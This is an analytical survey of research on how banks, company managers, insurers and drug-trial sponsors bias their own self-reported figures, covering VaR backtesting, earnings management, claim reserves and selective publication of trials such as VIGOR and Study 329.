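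They grouped banks by their number of breaches over the previous three quarters, because an accurate model would produce roughly one more in the fourth. Among banks close to the line, those with two or three breaches averaged 0.50 in the next quarter, while those with four or more averaged 2.48, almost five times as many. Low equity was also associated with more additional breaches for banks above the line than for those below it.

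That comparison depends on only 24 bank-quarters in the yellow group, 21 of them close to the line. A bank with a poor model would also tend to have many breaches in consecutive quarters, which would produce a gap between the groups without any incentive. Begley and colleagues therefore moved the line to three, five and six breaches, where the incentive does not change, and found no significant effect of equity at any of these false lines. In the full data, though, the estimates at the false lines had the same sign as the estimate at the real line and were about 60% as large. With so few observations, that difference in size could easily be chance.

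Other tests fit deliberate under-reporting better. The link with equity hardly weakened when the researchers dropped 2007, the year in which outdated models should have failed most. It was somewhat weaker but still present when they adjusted for each bank's breaches in the previous quarter. It was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which save more from a low VaR, and after a fall in the bank's share price, when raising capital is harder. Reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little equity, which suggests such banks used their discretion over the volatility estimate.

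But when the researchers excluded the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, and kept their adjustments for bank and quarter, the link was indistinguishable from zero. Breaches were so rare in the other years that the test had little data. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the crisis, when models built in good faith were most likely to fail. Weak banks probably under-reported their risk during the crisis, but the evidence does not establish that they did so on purpose or in ordinary years.

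Under-reporting risk in a crisis would make sense for a bank weighing costs and benefits, because new capital is most expensive then, while the penalty schedule is the same in good years and bad. The bank can face the penalty later, when capital is cheaper. Begley and colleagues suggest varying the penalty with the bank's own capital and the state of the banking system. They also suggest comparing each bank's breaches with the average for all banks in the same quarter, which would help supervisors separate a general shock from one bank's low forecasts.

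### Which choices weaker banks make

A count of breaches does not show how a bank calculated its VaR. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, extends the same kind of data to 2019 for 17 banks and records three choices that the rules left open.

A bank can simulate future losses by replaying past market movements or by using Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random scenarios from estimated patterns. Monte Carlo was associated with a VaR at least 10% higher and 57% fewer breaches. A bank can also model ten-day losses directly or scale up a one-day figure, and scaling up was associated with a VaR at least 13% higher. Using more than the required one year of past data was associated with a VaR about 50% higher. This last estimate is the weakest because only one bank changed its choice during the period, so it mainly compares different banks, which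 may differ in many other ways.

Mariathasan and colleagues found that banks with low equity were on average about 30% less likely to make the conservative choice. The less conservative choices had no meaningful effect on the chance of a penalty. Most of these banks had so few breaches in normal times that they could have some more and still stay in the green zone.

Each of these choices is legitimate, and a weak bank might have other reasons to make them. Replaying past movements is simpler than Monte Carlo, and a bank short of money may prefer a cheaper system. A bank with a simple, safe portfolio might not need anything more complex. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the later version of the paper, states in its abstract that banks with the softer simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting lower risk to the regulator. This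 counts against the explanation that they chose the method because their portfolios were simple and safe.

Supervisors seem to have limited the effect somewhat. The banks disclosed 252 model changes that needed approval, about 60% of which lowered capital requirements. Banks with low equity were no more likely than others to get approval for a looser model. Rejected applications are not public, so this could mean either that supervisors turned these banks down more often or that the banks did not apply more often. In countries with more supervisors per bank, strong and weak banks made more similar choices.

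### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

Outsiders rarely see the discussions behind a change of model. JPMorgan Chase is an exception because the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal emails for its report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The bank's Chief Investment Office had built enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, one of the office's London staff, the "London Whale". The positions lost at least $6.2 billion.

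In mid-January 2012 the office's rising VaR pushed the whole bank above its internal limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office completed a new VaR model. When the bank adopted the model at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, though the office had made no corresponding cut in its positions. This brought the bank back under its limit, and the traders went on to enlarge the positions.

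Staff had expected the fall and forecast a 44% reduction in an internal message that month. Managers had also told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. So the people who wanted the new model knew it would produce a lower figure and had two reasons to want that.

The model also contained plain mistakes. Staff ran it on spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. JPMorgan's own review, published in January 2013, found a formula that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which understated market volatility. In May 2012 the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

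The incentive could have mattered even if nobody planned the spreadsheet error. The traders would probably have searched the new model for mistakes if it had doubled the office's VaR. Instead, it halved the VaR, as they had hoped, and the mistakes remained for more than three months. Backtesting was poorly suited to catching them in time because it counts breaches over a whole year.

### Expected shortfall and the rules in 2026

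VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its threshold. A position with a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion, and no other possible loss, has a 99% VaR of zero. In 2019 the Basel Committee finalized rules that instead base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The expected shortfall of this position is $200 million.

Expected shortfall closes that gap but leaves banks discretion over the model. Mariathasan and colleagues note that it is more sensitive than VaR to how far back the data go. Supervisors will still check the models by counting VaR breaches. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* covers backtesting for individual trading desks as well as whole banks. Under the new standard, a desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99% VaR in a year must switch to the standardized calculation. For a desk that under-reports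 heavily, that switch is a more serious threat than a higher multiplier.

Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, argues that the new rules weaken the incentive to report honestly because they halve the penalties. The largest addition to the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.5, but the basic multiplier also falls from 3 to 1.5, so the top penalty still increases capital by a third. More troublingly, she finds that the old penalties made banks only slightly more likely to adopt models with higher capital requirements. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported lower risk and had more breaches.

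The Basel Committee lists its 1996 backtesting framework as superseded, but some countries have not yet put the new trading rules into force. Canada and Japan applied them in 2024. The European Union has postponed them to January 2027, when the British version also begins, and American regulators had not finalized theirs by early December 2026. In the EU, Britain and the United States, banks that use their own models still calculate their capital for trading risk from VaR and a second VaR based on a period of market stress, which regulators added after the financial crisis.

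## Accounting estimates that managers choose

A bank's risk models determine how much shareholders' money it needs. Its accounts, which determine how much it has, also depend on estimates the bank makes itself, as any large company's accounts do.

Accountants try to record income and costs in the year they belong to, which is often not the year in which cash changes hands. Accruals are the adjustments that turn cash flow into profit, and many of them require a forecast. If customers owe a company $10 million at year end, the company must estimate how much they will never pay. Putting the figure at 3% instead of 5% raises the year's profit by $200,000. A $10 million machine costs $1.25 million a year if the company expects it to last eight years, but $1 million if it expects ten. An insurer must estimate how much it will eventually pay for accidents that have already happened.

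A company usually has to correct a wrong estimate later. If 5% of the customers fail to pay after all, it records the missing $200,000 as a cost the following year. Accruals therefore mostly move profit from one year to another, but the timing can matter a great deal to a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit, or to a weak insurer whose regulator is about to read this year's accounts.

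### Bonuses with a floor and a cap

Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, collected the bonus contracts of 94 large American industrial companies, covering 1,527 company-years (one company in one year) between 1930 and 1980. A typical contract paid no bonus until profit reached a floor, then let the company pay out a fixed share of the profit above it. For example, Standard Oil of California's 1980 plan set aside 2% of profit above 6% of the company's capital. In 447 of the company-years, the contract also set a profit level above which the bonus stopped growing.

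Under such a contract, a manager sometimes gains by reporting a lower profit. Suppose the floor is $100 million, the cap is $150 million and the manager can move up to $10 million of profit between this year and the next. If profit before any adjustment is $120 million, the manager gains by adding $10 million this year. If it is $170 million, the last $20 million earns no bonus, so the manager gains by moving $10 million to next year. If it is $80 million, adding $10 million would not reach the floor, so the manager again gains by lowering this year's profit, for example by writing off old stock early.

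Accruals broadly followed this pattern. Inventory accruals raised profit in 80% of company-years when the bonus varied with profit, but in only 59% when profit was below the floor and 69% when it was above the cap. For plans without a cap, total accruals averaged −3.7% of assets below the floor and −1.6% above it, as Healy expected, but negative accruals were no more common below the floor.

Part of the pattern could come from how Healy grouped the companies. He used reported profit to decide which companies were below the floor, and reported profit includes accruals. A company with large negative accruals for ordinary reasons was therefore more likely to land in that group. The cap has a similar problem, because Healy used cash flow to decide which companies had passed it. An unexpected rise in demand increases cash flow and reduces inventory, which lowers accruals without any decision by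 the manager.

To deal with the problem at the cap, Healy compared companies that had passed their cap with companies that had similar cash flows and no cap. Accruals were lower at the capped companies in nine of ten comparisons, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The evidence that managers hold back profit is therefore stronger for companies above a cap than for those below a floor. The result also suggests that the manager's own reward can outweigh the company's usual interest in reporting a high profit.

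### The Jones model and import relief

Managers do not choose most accruals. A company with many factories has heavy depreciation every year, and one with growing sales has more unpaid bills from customers. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, tried to separate these normal accruals from the ones managers choose. Researchers usually write the Jones model as

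TA / A = a × (1 / A) + b₁ × (ΔREV / A) + b₂ × (PPE / A) + e

where TA is total accruals for the year, A is the company's assets at the start of the year, ΔREV is the change in revenue and PPE is the value of its property, plant and equipment. The researcher estimates a, b₁ and b₂ from years or companies that have no special reason to distort profit. The residual, e, is the part of accruals that the equation does not predict. Researchers call it discretionary accruals and treat it as a measure of how far managers have moved profit.

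Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and equipment worth $60 million, and its revenue has fallen by $10 million. If a is zero, b₁ is 0.05 and b₂ is −0.06, the model predicts accruals of −$4.1 million. If actual accruals are −$7 million, discretionary accruals are −$2.9 million, and a researcher would suspect the managers of lowering profit by about $2.9 million.

Jones applied the method to companies with an unusual reason to report low profits. The US International Trade Commission investigates whether imports have injured an American industry, and an industry that looks unprofitable has a better case for protection. She used each company's history to estimate its normal accruals. In the year the commission completed its investigation, the companies' accruals lowered profit by more than the model predicted.

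Later research on trade cases supports the incentive explanation. *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, from the Smith School of Business, found that the effect was stronger in private firms. A listed company that reports a bad year to win a tariff also hurts its share price, so it has less to gain.

### What else the residual contains

The residual includes anything the equation leaves out, so a badly specified model can falsely indicate manipulation. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh (2017), in *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices*, found that the usual models do not allow properly for growth when researchers apply them to quarterly accounts. A fast-growing company normally builds up stock and unpaid bills, and the model can misclassify these as discretionary.

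Profitability causes a related problem. *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms* (Fiechter and Wallmeier, 2026) traces it to an assumption in the Jones model, which does not account for the fact that true profitability usually stays close to a normal range. If every company truly earned 10% of its assets, any company reporting 14% would have accruals 4 points too high, whether through manipulation or honest error. Even when true profitability varies, companies that report high profits tend to have positive residuals, and those that report low profits tend to have negative ones. A researcher who picks companies because they reported unusual profits will therefore tend to find "discretion" in the expected direction. Sorting the German loans by reported default risk raised the same difficulty.

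This may have affected Jones's result, because companies that ask for protection from imports are usually doing badly. Comparing each company with its own past does not fully solve the problem if the year of the investigation is also the company's worst.

Fiechter and Wallmeier tested several versions of the model by adding artificial distortions to the accounts of American companies from 1987 to 2022 and checking which versions detected them. The versions performed about equally well on companies chosen at random, but they differed substantially on companies chosen by profitability, where the wrong version could give biased results. They recommend adding a control for profitability when companies are selected on reported profit. By a count they cite, 42 of 93 studies in leading journals between 2016 and 2020 used such a control. Not every study needs one, but the differences in method often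 make results hard to compare across studies.

### Too few small losses

Researchers can look for distortion without a model of normal accruals by checking whether reported figures bunch just inside a limit. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked at how many companies reported each level of profit. They found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. Year-to-year changes in profit showed the same pattern, with unusually few small decreases and unusually many small increases.

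The pattern could partly come from how researchers prepare the data. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) describe an argument by Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton that the jump at zero reflects scaling and sample selection. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers often divide profit by the market value of the company's shares. But investors value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones. Suppose one company earns a cent per share and its shares cost $10, while another loses a cent per share and its shares cost $2.50. After scaling, the profit is 0.1% and the loss is 0.4%. The loss is now further from zero than the profit, which leaves a gap just below zero even though neither company has distorted anything. Dropping companies whose share price is missing would widen the gap if those companies more often had losses.

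This explanation works less well for the shortage of small decreases in profit. A company whose profit fell from $50 million to $49 million is still profitable, so the difference in how investors value profits and losses should not matter much. Scaling may therefore explain some of the jump at zero but not the whole pattern.

A jump also doesn't show how companies reached a small profit. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, note that researchers have no strong evidence linking it to discretionary accruals. The amounts needed to turn a small loss into a small profit may be too small for accrual models to detect. Companies could also have cut spending or sold more, and some of that is good management. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found unusual operating decisions among companies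 with small profits. His further tests suggested that these companies were more likely to be avoiding losses than responding sensibly to business conditions.

### Insurers' claim reserves

An insurer's claim reserve is a judgment about risk, unlike most accounting estimates, which concern ordinary costs. It is the amount the insurer expects to pay on accidents that have already happened, including some not yet reported. The reserve is usually the largest liability of a property-casualty insurer, which covers such things as cars, buildings and legal claims. A small error in it can greatly change how strong the insurer appears. An insurer with $100 million of assets, $80 million of reserves and no other debts appears to have $20 million of capital. If the claims eventually cost $88 million, it really had $12 million.

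Regulators watch insurers with little capital more closely and can restrict what they do. Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, expected financially weak insurers to gain most from a low reserve. She found that they set lower reserves than other insurers, after allowing for economic conditions outside their control. Insurers close to the point where regulators would step in understated their reserves even more.

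Insurers' claims reserves are easier to check than most accounting estimates because the amounts eventually paid show what the reserve should have been. American insurers must also report how their earlier estimates change as they pay claims, so outsiders can track the errors. Comparing insurers helps to exclude errors caused by surprises that affected all of them, such as a rise in repair costs.

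However, financial weakness and low reserves can have a common cause. Unexpectedly expensive claims make an insurer poorer and also mean that it reserved too little. An insurer with poor forecasters may also underprice its policies and lose money. These explanations fit the general difference between weak and strong insurers, but they fit the extra understatement near regulatory attention less well, because there is no obvious reason for luck or skill to worsen there. This extra understatement resembles the extra breaches at trading banks already in the yellow zone.

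Underestimating claims can make an insurer insolvent. The rating firm A.M. Best examined 871 American property-casualty insurers that had run into financial trouble over 34 years and identified the main cause for 562 of them. Deficient reserves or inadequate pricing was the most common cause, at 37.2%, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Best Study Finds Insurers' Insolvency Causes* (2004). The figure reflects how much these estimates matter, but it combines two causes and includes honest mistakes, so it does not measure how often managers distort them.

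### Loan-loss provisions

Banks make a similar estimate of their losses on loans that borrowers may not repay, and record it in advance as a cost called a provision. A provision reduces profit, and so reduces the shareholders' money available to meet the capital requirement. A bank short of capital therefore gains from a low provision as well as from a low default estimate. In a very good year, a bank may prefer a high provision because it leaves profit in reserve for a worse year.

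Before the financial crisis, accounting rules generally let banks record a loan loss only after something had gone wrong, such as a missed payment. Critics said those rules led banks to set aside too little money for losses, too late, and standard-setters replaced them with rules based on expected losses. The international standard, IFRS 9, took effect in 2018. The American version took effect for most large listed banks in 2020 and for other lenders by 2023.

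Under IFRS 9, a bank initially provides for losses from defaults expected within the next 12 months. If the borrower's credit risk rises significantly, the bank must provide for expected losses over the whole remaining life of the loan. Suppose a €10 million loan has three years left, the bank would lose 45% of it in a default, and the borrower's yearly chance of default has risen to 2%. Ignoring interest, the 12-month provision is €90,000 and the lifetime provision is about €265,000. The bank judges whether the rise is significant, within limits such as a presumption of significance once a payment is 30 days late. By judging that the rise is not significant, the bank can record a provision about €175,000 smaller without changing its default estimate. The American rules avoid this choice by requiring lifetime provisions from the start, but they make every provision depend on a longer forecast.

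The pandemic was an early test of the new rules. Large American banks raised their provisions sharply in the first half of 2020, then released much of the money in 2021, after government support had kept defaults low. They had overestimated their losses, which is evidence against the idea that banks always underestimate them. But investors expected bad news from every bank at the time, so a cautious forecast hurt a bank less than usual. The episode is therefore little evidence of what a weak bank does when its rivals are reporting good results.

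Capital rules also limit what some banks can gain from low provisions. A bank that uses its own default estimates to calculate capital must compare its provisions with the expected loss those estimates imply, and subtract any shortfall from its capital. This helps only if the default estimates are sound, and Behn and colleagues found that German banks' estimates were too low for loans whose capital requirements depended on them. A similar direct test of provisions would need two banks' provisions for the same borrower, but published accounts give only totals for large groups of loans.

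### The finance chiefs' own estimate

All these studies infer what managers did from the figures they published. Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013), in *Earnings Quality*, asked the people who produce the figures. They surveyed 169 finance chiefs of listed American companies and interviewed 12. In the survey, they asked what share of companies, in any given year, use discretion within the accounting rules to report profits that misrepresent how the business is doing. They asked about companies in general because few respondents would have admitted to doing this at their own.

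The average answer was 18.4%. The finance chiefs thought that a typical company doing this misstated its earnings per share by about 10%, and that 60% of the misstatements raised profit and 40% lowered it. Their answers imply that about 11% of companies overstate profit in a given year and about 7% understate it.

These numbers are opinions about other companies, and the respondents disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Finance chiefs of private companies gave an average of 30.4%. Only about 5% of those invited took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Still, finance chiefs know how much room the rules leave, and 99.4% of those at listed companies believed at least some firms misuse it.

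A researcher who looks only for inflated profits would miss two-fifths of the misstatements the finance chiefs described, including the hidden reserves that let a company report smooth growth later.

Other accounting scholars think the problem is much smaller. Gerakos and colleagues describe a 2013 critique in which Ray Ball condemned the belief that earnings management is "rife". Ball argued that the published estimates imply implausibly large distortions, and asked how academics could detect them from public accounts when auditors, who see far more, apparently do not. His objection is strong against studies that treat every large residual as manipulation, but weaker against the finance chiefs' figures, because an auditor may find each estimate acceptable and have no grounds to object when they all lean the same way.

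Discretion can also make accounts more informative. A company that knows its customers pay reliably should set aside less for bad debts than its competitors do. An accrual model would count the difference as discretionary, even though the lower figure is more accurate. Dichev and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to tell such choices from self-interested ones using published data. They avoided this problem in their survey by asking only about profits that misrepresent performance. In the same survey, 44.4% of finance chiefs wanted standard-setters to allow more judgment in reporting, and 47.9% wanted more detailed guidance. Several interviewees said that fear of lawsuits made companies and auditors prefer a rule they could say they had followed.

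### From accruals to real decisions

Stricter rules on estimates may lead managers to raise reported profit by changing the company's operations instead. A company that cannot justify a lower figure for bad debts can still cancel its advertising in December. Researchers call this real earnings management because it changes what the company does, not just how it reports.

Gerakos and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that normally has sales of $100 and costs of $60, and earns $40. One year its sales fall to $90. If managers understate bad debts by $10, they can still report $40, but they must report $30 the next year, when the debts fall due. Total profit over the two years is unchanged. If they cut advertising by $10 instead, they also report $40, but the missing advertising reduces the next year's sales to $85 and profit to $25, which permanently costs shareholders $5.

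After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts and raised the penalties for false certification. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that accrual-based earnings management, in which managers adjust accounting estimates, rose from 1987 until the Act and then fell. Real earnings management, in which they change business decisions such as when to spend, declined before the Act and rose afterwards. They concluded that companies had switched from the first method to the second.

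That conclusion fits the incentives, since managers can face legal trouble over an estimate they certified but not over canceling an advertisement. But the Act covered listed companies all at once, so its effect is hard to separate from those of the scandals and the end of the stock-market boom, which changed managers' behavior and auditors' caution at about the same time. Gerakos and colleagues add that such comparisons depend on how well each kind of earnings management is measured. If the measure of accruals is more or less accurate than the measure of real decisions, the apparent balance between the two can be misleading.

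One study looked for manipulation in the following year's profit. An inflated accrual should reverse through later accruals, while a harmful spending cut should show up mainly in later cash flow. The study compared 3,268 company-years with a small rise in profit but no growth in sales with 19,597 that had a similar rise and growing sales. For each extra dollar of current profit, the next year's change in profit was about 14 cents lower in the group without sales growth. About 8 cents of this came through cash flow and 6 cents through accruals, which is consistent with companies both inflating accruals and cutting spending. But companies without sales growth may also have less durable profits for ordinary commercial reasons, so manipulation may not explain the whole difference.

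Gerakos and colleagues found signs only of accrual management at companies that barely met analysts' forecasts in the last quarter of the year. With a few weeks left, managers have little time to change how the business runs, but they can still revise an estimate.

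## Drug trials run and reported by their sponsors

If an insurer sets aside too little for claims, its accounts show the error when it eventually pays them. Nothing automatically corrects a drug company's estimate of its own product in this way. The sponsor of a drug trial is the company that pays for it and usually owns the data. It tests whether the drug works and what harm it does, and often helps write the article that doctors read. If the drug raises the risk of something common, such as a heart attack, a doctor with a few dozen patients on it is unlikely to notice.

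### Choices open to the sponsor

Trials assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparator (a placebo or another treatment). Random assignment stops the sponsor from giving the drug to the healthier patients, but it leaves many other decisions to the sponsor. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial* (2017) lists several points where a sponsor can influence the outcome, including the question, the design, the analysis and the choice of results to report.

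Suppose a company is testing a new painkiller. If the trial compares it with a placebo, the drug can look good even if an older painkiller works better. If the trial compares it with an unusually high dose of the older painkiller, the new drug will seem to have few side effects. An eight-week trial will miss any harm that takes a year to develop. The company can also measure many outcomes and emphasize the best one. If the drug is useless and the company measures ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit. After the trial, staff can record a suicide attempt under a mild heading, or the company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Outsiders find most of these choices harder to challenge than a falsified reading.

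### Sponsored trials compared with others

Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives the review's main results. A risk ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

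| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones did. The evidence on harms is too limited to show whether the two groups differ.

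Poor technique does not explain the gap. Industry-sponsored studies had better blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. The two groups did not differ on the other standard measures of quality, such as how researchers randomized patients and how many they lost track of. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard tools for assessing studies miss an industry bias.

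Sponsored trials could also have better results without any bias. A company may pay for a large trial only when earlier studies suggest that its drug will succeed, while a public funder may prefer questions on which experts disagree. But this would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored trials match their own results less often than in other trials.

Later studies have tried to separate a sponsor's money from its influence. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and in 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. These trials were all highly cited, though, and favorable results probably attract citations. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects* found that trials at high risk of influence from the funder exaggerated treatment effects by 12% on average. The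 researchers wanted confirmation of their results, which differed from those of earlier studies.

### Antidepressant trials at the regulator and in journals

Checks of study quality rely heavily on what the published article discloses, so they can miss unpublished trials and outcomes that the researchers switched. Detecting these requires a second record of the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one, because a company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. The company states in advance how it will analyze the data, then submits the results of that analysis and the raw data.

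*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The trials tested 12 antidepressants on 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged each trial on the main outcome the company chose beforehand. Trials classed as "questionable" include those that failed on the main outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

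| FDA's judgment | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials were positive, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 were positive, or 51%. In all 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the result on the planned main outcome was not significant, and the authors presented another, positive result as the main one. Nine of the 11 left out the planned result.

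Turner and colleagues also measured how much this inflated the drugs' apparent benefit, using the effect size (the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores). The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data for all trials and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. In the FDA's data for only the trials that reached a journal, it was 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from missing trials and 0.04 from how articles reported the others.

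All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, so the articles exaggerated a real benefit. The study can't show whether trials were missing because companies didn't submit them or because journals rejected them. Journals had less to do with the switched outcomes, because someone had to write those articles before a journal could publish them.

The follow-up, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as unsuccessful, six were not published, and two were published only in a joint article that used a different method for handling dropouts and reported a positive result. The share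 of unsuccessful trials that were reported accurately had risen from 11% in the original study to 47%.

Effect size inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it almost disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But the lower figure is based on only four drugs. Five of the six missing trials were of one drug, vilazodone, while the two newest drugs had no missing or misreported trials. Policy changes at a few companies could explain much of the difference.

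### Harms missing from journal articles

The antidepressant comparisons cover only how well the drugs worked. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) covers adverse events, which are any harmful occurrences during treatment, whether or not the drug caused them. It reviews 28 studies that compared journal articles with unpublished sources, such as companies' full trial reports. Where researchers could match the two versions of a trial, a median of 46% of articles gave information on adverse events, against 95% of the unpublished documents. Someone relying on the articles alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%.

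Even so, adding the unpublished data usually made little difference to the estimated risk. It made the estimate more precise in 15 of 20 pooled analyses but seldom changed its direction or statistical significance. If articles omit similar shares of events from the drug and placebo groups, the ratio between the groups stays about right. The loss of precision matters most for rare harms, which are hard to detect even with full data. Golder and colleagues warn against being reassured by 20 analyses out of thousands. But large discrepancies may be more likely to get published, which would make the share of events missing from articles look too high.

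Some of these omissions may reflect limited space in journals. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared the entries for 202 trials in the American public registry with the trials' published articles. It found that 99% of the registry entries reported all serious adverse events for each treatment group, against 63% of the articles. The registry has a fixed form for these figures, while authors choose what goes into an article. To find out whether a sponsor used that choice to hide a harm, researchers need to know what the sponsor knew when the article appeared.

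### Three heart attacks in the Vioxx trial

Some of that evidence comes from VIGOR, Merck's trial comparing its painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) with an older drug, naproxen, in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck ran it mainly to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, but the researchers also recorded heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Merck had a lot to gain from favorable results. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) describes an aggressive marketing campaign in the year from August 2000, when Merck was also asking the FDA to approve the drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

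The article counted 17 heart attacks among patients on Vioxx and 4 among those on naproxen. It left out three more, all among patients on Vioxx. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), by the journal's editors, reports that a memo of 5 July 2000 showed that at least two of the article's authors knew about the three cases. The memo was written at least two weeks before the first revision was submitted and four and a half months before publication. A computer disk also showed that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted. HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data* reports the editors' account that a Merck editor deleted the data, which included the numbers of heart attacks and deaths.

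Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a preset cut-off date and did not materially change the article's conclusions. Setting a cut-off in advance is a legitimate safeguard, since it stops a company from ending the count when the figures look best. Because the later count covers a longer period, the extra cases hardly changed the rate of heart attacks on Vioxx, which rose from about 7.3 to 7.4 per 1,000 patient-years. The relative risk rose from 4.25 to 5.00 only because nobody on naproxen had a heart attack in the extra time.

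Merck's reply is weaker on the question of which patients were at risk. The article divided patients into two groups: those whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin to protect their hearts, and everyone else. It concluded that the risk differed between the groups. In the second group, there were 9 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.25 (confidence interval 0.63 to 10.02). With the three extra cases, the relative risk was 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78). Neither result could show that Vioxx was safe for ordinary patients, but the first made it easier to believe. The cut-off date also doesn't obviously explain the deletion.

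The way the article presented the heart attacks probably mattered more than the missing cases. It attributed the difference to naproxen lowering the risk rather than Vioxx raising it. Because the trial had no placebo group, its results fit either explanation. Later studies suggested that naproxen lowers the risk of a heart attack by around 14%, far too little to explain a fourfold difference.

### Study 329

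SmithKline Beecham, which became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, ran Study 329 in the 1990s to test its antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. The trial randomly assigned 275 patients to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. In a 2001 article, Martin Keller and colleagues called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the trial from the company's records and concluded that paroxetine was neither well tolerated nor effective.

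Le Noury and colleagues did not dispute the company's figures for the main outcomes. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference was not significant and was well below the 4 points the company's protocol treated as clinically meaningful. The original article instead relied on four outcomes that were not in the protocol, the only ones with significant results. According to the company's internal report, these outcomes came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, nobody chose them for their results. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never obtained a record of it.

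The counts of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behavior also differed. The article reported 5 on paroxetine and 1 on placebo, while the company's internal report had 7 and 1. The reanalysis found 11 and 2, partly because it included the weeks when patients were coming off the drug. If paroxetine made no difference, a gap at least as large as the article's would arise by chance about 21% of the time, and one at least as large as the reanalysis's about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Le Noury and colleagues did not run such tests on harms, because they know of no valid way to interpret them.

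The classification of adverse events hid some of the difference between paroxetine and placebo. The company mostly coded suicidal behavior as "emotional lability". The article also grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without headaches and dizziness, the counts are 61 and 15, and the rate per patient on paroxetine is almost 4 times the placebo rate instead of about 1.7 times.

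The high dose of imipramine probably helped paroxetine too, by making it look easier to tolerate. Patients on imipramine took an average of 206 mg a day, compared with 140 mg in the company's earlier trials in adults. In the company's figures, 30 of the 95 imipramine patients dropped out because of adverse events, compared with 11 of the 93 on paroxetine.

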